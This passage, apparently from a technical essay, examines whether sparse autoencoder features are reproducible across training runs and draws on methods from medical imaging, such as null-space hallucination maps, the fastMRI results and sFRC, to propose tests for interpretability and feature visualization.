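Runs of the ordinary SAE with a shared start agreed best in both cases. In another experiment on Pythia, the archetypal SAEs had random starts too. Their runs began about 0.88 apart, by a slightly different measure of distance, and were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. By then, ordinary SAEs were within 0.17 of each other.

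They also identify a problem with using cosines to measure agreement. If all activations share a large average component, directions that include it have a high cosine whatever else they contain. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding a shared component of 3 gives (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.9. Before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean, the typical cosine between cluster averages was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2. Afterwards it was almost zero. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung report that the public code does not do so.

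Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their paper mentions a similar trend in stability when 5 or 10 percent of the data changed. But cluster averages from such similar datasets would probably still be close together, so this trend would not fully answer the objection.

The criticism of the original comparison is convincing, because the shared start is visible in the published code and makes the comparison unequal regardless of later results. The evidence that the constraint does not help at all is weaker, because Brzozowski and Chung tested only one set of training settings, one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, while the original work used all of ImageNet and several vision networks.

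Fel and colleagues also made collages of known objects and tested whether single features could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were correct about 94 to 96 percent of the time, and other SAEs about 80 to 83 percent. This is better evidence for the method than agreement between runs, because the correct answers were known. But Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat this test with an ordinary SAE started from cluster averages, so the starting point might explain some of this advantage too.

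### What agreement can't establish

Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the runs start far apart and converge, something in the data or the method has drawn them together. If they start close together and stay close, their final agreement is not evidence of convergence.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same seed. Another group had reported success in matching features between neighbouring layers with these SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

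Runs from different starting points may all converge on an artifact if they share a prior. In the two-pixel example, the smoothness penalty gives (5, 5) from every starting point. The comparison of SAE types on GPT-2 may contain a milder case. In SAEs with a penalty on the sum of absolute values, 0.3 percent of features were unstable, compared with 9.8 percent in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. But the SAEs with the penalty explained 83 percent of the variation in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89 percent. Some of the agreement between runs with the penalty may therefore come from the penalty rather than from GPT-2. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each type of SAE is biased towards finding only some of the concepts in a model. Training the same type again would repeat that bias.

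The same caution applies to a newer remedy, *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which forces the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. SAEs trained this way agreed more closely across seeds than ordinary ones and also reconstructed activations better, which makes the method more attractive than one that improves agreement by reducing accuracy. But the constraint is still an assumption, and closer agreement does not establish that the features are the right ones.

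The rate at which a feature reappears across SAE runs has no equivalent of the FSC's 0.143 threshold. Microscopists can convert an FSC into an estimated correlation with the truth because they assume that the noise in the two halves of the data is independent and that everything else is signal. Nobody has a comparable model of how SAE runs go wrong. A feature that returns in 95 percent of runs is highly reproducible, but that doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the network uses it.

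### Splitting the training data as well as the seed

Both large seed studies gave every SAE the same data, so they could not show whether a feature depended on the particular training text. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), used a seed that changed both the starting weights and the training samples, and reported that its results were robust across two seeds. Changing both is a stricter test, but it can't show which change caused a disagreement between runs.

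The following design, which is a proposal, separates the two. A researcher would divide a large collection of text into sets A and B and train several SAEs on each, using some of the same seeds for both sets. Three kinds of comparison are then possible:

| Data | Seed | What disagreement would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The starting weights |
| Different | Same | The choice of text, though the shared start may hide some of its effect |
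| Different | Different | Both, as in a comparison of independent half-maps |

The two sets should not share documents, and preferably not websites or authors either. Copies of the same article in both sets will create false agreement, just as repeated flashes from one molecule do. For each set, the researcher should also separately work out everything that depends on the data, including the average activation, any cluster averages and the training settings. The comparison itself would use a third set of text that no SAE was trained on. Besides matching directions, the researcher could check whether matched features are active on the same passages.

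Splitting the data leaves microscopists with noisier half-maps, because they have a limited number of pictures. A researcher with access to the network can usually collect more activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on one billion tokens from a text sample of about ten billion, so they could have drawn two separate sets of full size. Training can also require little computing. Brzozowski and Chung report that one SAE took about 13 minutes to train on 50 million tokens with a single graphics card, so twenty SAEs of that size would take a little over four hours.

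A feature that appears only with set A may be real rather than an artifact. For example, if only set A contains chess games, only the SAEs trained on it are likely to learn a feature for chess notation. Before rejecting such a feature, the researcher should check how common passages like those that activate it are in set B. If they are rare, the researcher should add some to set B and train again.

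If only the text is split, the two SAEs still have the same type, size and sparsity. The researcher could vary these too, for example by comparing a TopK SAE trained on A with an absolute-value SAE trained on B. Running the same comparisons on a network with a few planted features would show how often a feature found under every split is also correct.

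## Separating measured detail from detail the prior supplied

Two half-maps made with the same prior can share detail that came only from the prior. Medical imagers look for such detail more directly, by working out which parts of an image the measurements could have determined and examining the rest separately.

### The null space

Suppose the true pixel values are (8, 2) and the reconstruction from the instrument that measures only the sum of two pixels shows (2, 8). Both sum to 10, so the error, (−6, 6), sums to zero. Any change of the form $(t, -t)$ leaves the reading the same, and these changes make up the instrument's null space.

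Every picture splits into a part the instrument measures and a part in the null space. Here the measured part is the average, repeated in both pixels. The truth is (5, 5) plus (3, −3), and the reconstruction is (5, 5) plus (−3, 3). The measured parts are identical, so the whole error lies in the null part.

For larger images, Bhadra and colleagues describe the instrument by a matrix $H$ that turns an object $\theta$ into readings. A second matrix, the pseudoinverse $H^+$, turns noise-free readings back into the smallest image that fits them, as measured by the sum of squared pixel values. The two parts are then

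$$\theta_{\text{meas}} = H^+H\,\theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{null}} = \theta - H^+H\,\theta$$

An MRI scanner, like a radio interferometer, measures striped patterns. In the simplest model of a shortened scan, the null space consists of the patterns the scanner skipped.

Instruments also measure some patterns too weakly to be useful. Suppose the two-pixel instrument gives a second reading, equal to 0.001 times the difference between the pixels, with noise of about 0.01. Dividing that reading by 0.001 gives an estimate of the difference, but with an error of about 10, as large as the total brightness. Bhadra and colleagues put such patterns in a "generalized" null space, along with the patterns the instrument cannot detect at all.

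### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues use this split to define two hallucination maps. The measurement-space map is the measured part of the reconstruction minus the pseudoinverse image. For (2, 8) it is zero everywhere. For the dim picture (2.5, 2.5) that a strong penalty produced earlier, it is (−2.5, −2.5). Anyone with the data and the matrix $H$ can calculate this map.

The null-space map is the null part of the reconstruction minus the null part of the true object. For (2, 8) it is (−6, 6). Calculating it requires both $H$ and the true object, so researchers can use it in simulations and on fully measured test scans, but not on a patient without a full scan.

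The null-space map is defined to be blank wherever the reconstruction has no null part, so it is blank for (5, 5), even though that picture is wrong by 3 in each pixel. Bhadra and colleagues define it this way because the pseudoinverse uses no prior, though they add that its image can still contain artifacts. Treating the pseudoinverse as free of a prior is partly a convention, since choosing the smallest image that fits the measurements is also an assumption.

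The researchers tested the null-space maps on a simulated scanner that skipped two thirds of its measurements. They compared three reconstruction methods, which were a U-Net (a neural network) trained on 2,500 images of adult brains, a total-variation penalty, and a method built on an untrained network. On new images of adults, the U-Net's maps showed milder errors than those of the other two methods. On images from children with epilepsy, recorded with different scanners, its errors were comparable to theirs and included false structures. The maps also helped to separate errors caused by a prior from errors with other causes. Noise added to the measurements created a false structure with all three methods, which appeared in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, because no prior had caused it.

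Many newer networks alternate between cleaning up the image and pulling it back towards the data, which reduces errors in the measured part, as Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*. Pulling the image back towards the data can't correct the null part. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) also distinguish hallucinations that contradict the measurements from those that fit them, and say that finding the second kind takes ground truth or expert knowledge. Expert knowledge may not be enough, since two experts who marked hallucinated patches in 50 images had low agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.30).

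*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests giving doctors a map of uncertainty or possible hallucinations with each image. Software can make this map by marking where several reconstructions differ. But in the null space, the prior alone determines how much they differ, as with the range of two-pixel answers.

Researchers can also calculate how wrong a reconstruction might be without knowing the truth. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) estimate the distance between the two most different realistic objects that could have produced the same measurement. If brightness can't be negative, the two-pixel candidates run from (0, 10) to (10, 0), which are 14.1 apart. Any single picture is at least 7.1 away from one of them, so no software can guarantee a smaller error. If the only realistic objects were (8, 2) and (7, 3), the distance would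 fall to 1.4. The bound therefore depends on which objects are counted as realistic, and it may be too low for a patient with an unusual abnormality that was left out.

### What radiologists saw in the fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a public test of learned reconstruction. The organizers took complete brain scans, removed three quarters or seven eighths of the data, and asked participants to reconstruct the images. A third track used scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. Eight groups submitted 19 entries.

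The organizers first ranked the entries by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows and averages the results. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Six radiologists then reviewed the top three entries in each track without knowing which team had made which images. They looked at 18 cases, including tumours and strokes, and ranked the entries by how well they showed the abnormality compared with the complete scan.

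In 16 of the 18 cases, the entry with the highest SSIM also got the best average rank, so SSIM was a fair guide to which method was better overall. But it was a poor guide to whether an image contained something false, since the following errors all appeared in images with high SSIM scores. One entry added a blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added what looked like a groove in the brain's surface or a large vessel. Some entries turned an abnormality into normal-looking anatomy. Several radiologists said none of the images made from an eighth of the data, or from the unfamiliar scanners, would be acceptable.

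Averaging explains much of this. If a false vessel affects 0.5 percent of an image and lowers the similarity there from 0.96 to 0.2, the average falls by only 0.004, which was the gap between first and second place in the track with the mildest shortening. One team, however, lost about 0.3 because it made the air around the head almost perfectly black, while the reference images contained noise there.

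### Small changes that produce false structures

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019), the researchers looked for failures deliberately. They tested six networks for MRI and CT, an X-ray method that combines views from many angles. For a network $f$, a scanner $A$ and data $y$, their software searched for a small change $r$ to the patient's image that makes

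$$\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|$$

as large as possible. The search resembles activation maximization, except that it aims for the greatest change in a picture instead of the greatest response from a unit. For several networks, it found changes almost invisible to the eye that produced severe artifacts. The smallest ones were the most worrying, because the resulting images still looked like plausible anatomy. Older methods based on sparsity were hardly affected by the same changes.

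Antun and colleagues also inserted playing-card symbols and letters into the images as known details. A network trained only on ellipses erased all of them. Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, reproduced them well, although it was among the least stable under tiny changes. A test with inserted details can therefore miss a tendency to add false ones. In a third test, three of the networks produced worse images when given more data per image than in training.

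In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues trace the instability to the null space, also called the kernel. In the two-pixel instrument, the faint second reading is 0.006 for the object (8, 2) and −0.006 for (2, 8). A network that recovers both objects exactly has to swap the two pixels when the reading changes by 0.012, and noise of 0.01 will often cause such a change. A method that always returns (5, 5) is stable but wrong about both objects. Gottschling and colleagues prove that successfully recovering objects that differ mainly in the null space makes a network unstable, whatever its design. They also found a false dark area in Deep MRI's output after adding ordinary random noise, without searching for the worst case.

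Researchers disagree about how far this applies in practice. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) object that Antun and colleagues computed worst-case changes only for the networks and then tried the same changes on the older methods. Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and searched for the worst case separately for each network and for total variation. In every setting, at least one network was as robust as total variation. They also found that training on noise-free data can make networks unstable and that adding noise during training is an effective remedy.

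The objection about unequal attacks is sound, but training noise is probably not the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks that Antun and colleagues tested, had trained on noisy data. Genzel and colleagues also don't claim that every learned method is stable. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) used changes too small to see to make two widely used networks draw a short white line that was not in the scan. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, they report that standard quality scores could not reliably distinguish the altered reconstructions from clean ones, and that researchers still disagree about which methods are robust.

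A worst-case search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the noise in a real scanner isn't chosen to cause one. Evidence from ordinary use is more relevant to patients. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned method for shortened MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, yet 84.8 percent of the shortened scans had new artifacts. Not all of these would mislead a doctor, but some resembled disease in the temporal lobes, where other scans of the same patients showed no lesions. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a report of a learned reconstruction that inserted a false cartilage injury.

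### Ring correlation on small patches

In March 2026, Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, published a way to locate such errors. Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), adapts the ring correlation that microscopists use to compare two images of one object. It works as follows:

1. Cut the learned reconstruction and a reference image, made from a complete scan, into matching patches.
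2. Calculate the ring correlation between the two patches at each level of detail, from coarse to fine.
3. Find the level at which the correlation drops to a chosen value.
4. Flag the patch if the drop comes at a coarser level than a second value, the hallucination threshold.

Checking an image patch by patch avoids SSIM's averaging problem, because a local error is no longer averaged over the whole image. In CT images, checks that used patches of 96 by 96 pixels or larger tended to miss hallucinations, and those that used patches of 32 by 32 or smaller produced too many false positives.

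The microscopists' threshold of 0.143 doesn't apply to two images made by different methods, so Kc and colleagues tuned their thresholds on known errors. For CT, they marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distortions in five images, with advice from a medical officer. They set the correlation value to 0.5 and the hallucination threshold to 0.33 cycles per millimetre, about a third of the highest frequency the pixels can represent. For MRI, they tuned on one image, guided by Bhadra and colleagues' null-space map. This gave a correlation value of 0.75 and thresholds of 0.16 cycles per pixel for the U-Net and 0.17 for total variation.

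In the CT test, a network sharpened images that had lost three quarters of their resolution in each direction. sFRC flagged 451 of 12,032 patches (3.7 percent) when the images resembled the training data and 787 (6.5 percent) when they came from sharper processing. The errors included two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and fat that looked like air, which radiologists treat as a warning sign when it appears in unexpected places. A newer network had better SSIM scores, but sFRC flagged more of its patches, including 901 from the sharper images. Kc and colleagues say this could reflect more hallucinations or more false alarms.

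The MRI test used four images:

| Reconstruction | Data used | Patches flagged, of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Fourier transform | All | 2 |
| Simple Fourier transform | Half | 22 |
| Simple Fourier transform | A third | 60 |
| U-Net | A third | 43 |
| Total variation | A third | 42 |

The flagged areas mostly overlapped with the null-space maps, and the medical officer found some anomaly in nearly all of them. Each method found errors that the other missed.

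sFRC flags lost detail as well as invented detail. In the CT test, it flagged 39 percent of the sharper patches after simple interpolation had enlarged them, and interpolation can blur a vessel but can't invent one. The "hallucination rate" therefore counts both kinds of error, and a person has to look at each patch to tell which it is. All the CT test images came from one patient, who also supplied the five tuning images. Kc and colleagues leave a full count of correct and false flags to later work.

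The method can't check a patient's image without a reference, so it is a test for developers rather than a safeguard during an examination. It doesn't need the scanner's matrix, which developers may not have and which can be too large to analyse. It is also a useful precedent for moving a check between fields, because the formula carried over from microscopy unchanged but the meaning of the result changed, and Kc and colleagues had to recalibrate it on known errors.

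### Inserting lesions and testing readers

Medical imagers also test whether an image is good enough for a particular job. In a typical task-based test, the researcher adds a faint simulated lesion to half of the scans and reconstructs them all. A reader then sees two images and has to pick the one with the lesion. The lesion has to go into the data before reconstruction, because otherwise the test can't show whether the software erases it.

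When a reader must pick which of two images contains a lesion, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. If the lesion raises the reader's impression that something is there by $d$ standard deviations, the reader is right with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 92 percent for $d = 2$ and 76 percent for $d = 1$. Suppose a learned method removes noise but also fades small lesions enough to lower $d$ from 2 to 1. Viewers might prefer its cleaner-looking images, even though they would miss the lesion more often.

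Software called a model observer can replace human readers when there are too many images. Kc and colleagues consider tests with inserted lesions suitable for learned reconstruction, unlike traditional measurements of sharpness and noise, which were designed for linear systems. But they caution that each test covers only the kind of lesion someone chose to insert, and hallucinations are hard to predict.

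### Image content that leaves a unit's response unchanged

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent split for feature visualizations, so the test proposed here is inferred from the definitions used in imaging. A unit that turns an image into a response takes the place of a scanner that turns a body into readings. The null space is then the set of changes to the image that leave the response the same.

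This is exact for a unit whose response is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$. Any picture splits into

$$x = \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w + x_\perp$$

where $x_\perp$ is at right angles to $w$ and has no effect on the response. Plain gradient ascent moves the picture only along $w$. Anything in $x_\perp$ must therefore come from the prior, counting the starting image and the other choices in the search as part of it.

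For example, the section on feature visualization used a unit with weights $w = (1, 3)$. With a penalty on fine detail, its picture was (1, 0.3), and the response to that picture is 1.9. The part of the picture along $w$ is (0.19, 0.57), and the rest is (0.81, −0.27), which makes up 67 percent of the picture's squared strength. Removing the rest leaves a picture with the unit's own proportion of 1 to 3. The researcher can make this split knowing only the unit, but would have needed the penalty's formula to undo the penalty directly.

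The split is hardly necessary for a linear unit, because a researcher could just display $w$. Such a unit constrains only one linear combination of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, and even a layer of 2,048 linear units would leave at least 148,480 dimensions free. Almost all of any natural-looking picture will therefore lie in the null space, so reporting the percentage is not very informative. Testing particular features that a reader might interpret, such as an eye or a patch of grass, is more useful.

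The word "hallucination" also fits less well here, because a unit has no true background for the picture to match, whereas a patient has a true null part that a reconstruction can get wrong. If grass in the picture has no effect on the response, it is irrelevant to what excites the unit, but it could still accurately show the setting in which the unit is usually active.

### Gradients and removal for nonlinear units

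For a nonlinear unit, the gradient $g$ of the response replaces $w$. A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the response by about $g \cdot \delta$, so small changes at right angles to $g$ have almost no effect. Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate $g$ for any image. This is an advantage over medical imaging, where, as Heckel and colleagues note, a scanner's matrix may be only partly known, for example when a patient moves.

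The gradient describes only small changes, however, so it can mislead about whole objects. Suppose a unit's response is the smaller of two pattern strengths, as if it needed both an eye and a nose. In a picture with strengths (3, 2), removing the first pattern lowers the response from 2 to 0, even though the gradient, (0, 1), suggests that this pattern is irrelevant. The gradient is also zero at an unconstrained peak of the response, so every part of the picture would seem irrelevant there.

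Researchers should therefore also remove parts of the picture. They could divide it into ten parts, replace each with something neutral and measure the response again. If removing a part doesn't lower the response, the prior probably supplied it. The main exception is redundancy. Suppose a unit's response equals the strength of the stronger of two patterns, and their strengths are 3 and 2. Removing the weaker pattern leaves the response at 3, even though the unit detects both. Removing parts in combination solves this, and ten parts have only 1,023 combinations, which a computer can test quickly.

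The choice of replacement matters more. A grey rectangle adds edges that may excite or suppress the unit, and it makes the image unlike anything in the training data. Researchers could compare several replacements, including blurred versions and pieces of real photographs, and trust only results that hold for most of them. They could also keep the response fixed and let the rest of the picture vary. Zhou and colleagues came close to this test in a diffusion experiment that changed the text prompt while holding a feature's activation nearly constant. Anything that changed in the images was not necessary for the activation.

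Iagaru and colleagues' bound suggests a way to measure this freedom, since their theory also covers nonlinear instruments. A researcher could collect photographs that excite a unit about equally and find the two that differ most. For one unit, the difference would probably be very large. The measurement would be more informative for feature inversion, where the picture has to match many activations at once. Either result would depend on how the researcher measures the difference between images, and pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning.

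The hand-built units proposed for the survey of settings would also show whether the removal test works. If one of these units responds only to stripes and a learned generator draws a zebra on a plain for it, the test should mark the stripes as necessary and the grass and sky as replaceable.

### MACO's map of importance

The feature visualization method MACO uses a transparency map to fade out areas of the picture that have little influence. Fel and colleagues warn that visualizations often contain repeated or unimportant elements, which can mislead a reader who is looking to confirm an idea. To make the map, their software averages the gradients that it already calculates at each step of the search, which adds almost no computing time.

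Averaging over many steps avoids relying on the gradient at the peak, where it may be close to zero. But the map can show only where the search was sensitive to the image, not which content there mattered. If a brown, furry ear lies in an opaque area, the unit may respond to the ear's outline while the fixed strengths of the striped patterns supply much of the texture. The average also includes early steps, when the picture looked quite different. For a linear unit, the gradient is the same at every step, so without random crops the map would be the same for any picture.

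Fel and colleagues present the map as an aid to reading the picture, but they don't test whether the faded areas are irrelevant. A researcher could test this by replacing those areas with other content and measuring the unit's response again, then doing the same with opaque areas of equal size. If the response fell about as much in both cases, the transparency would not show which areas the unit's response depends on.
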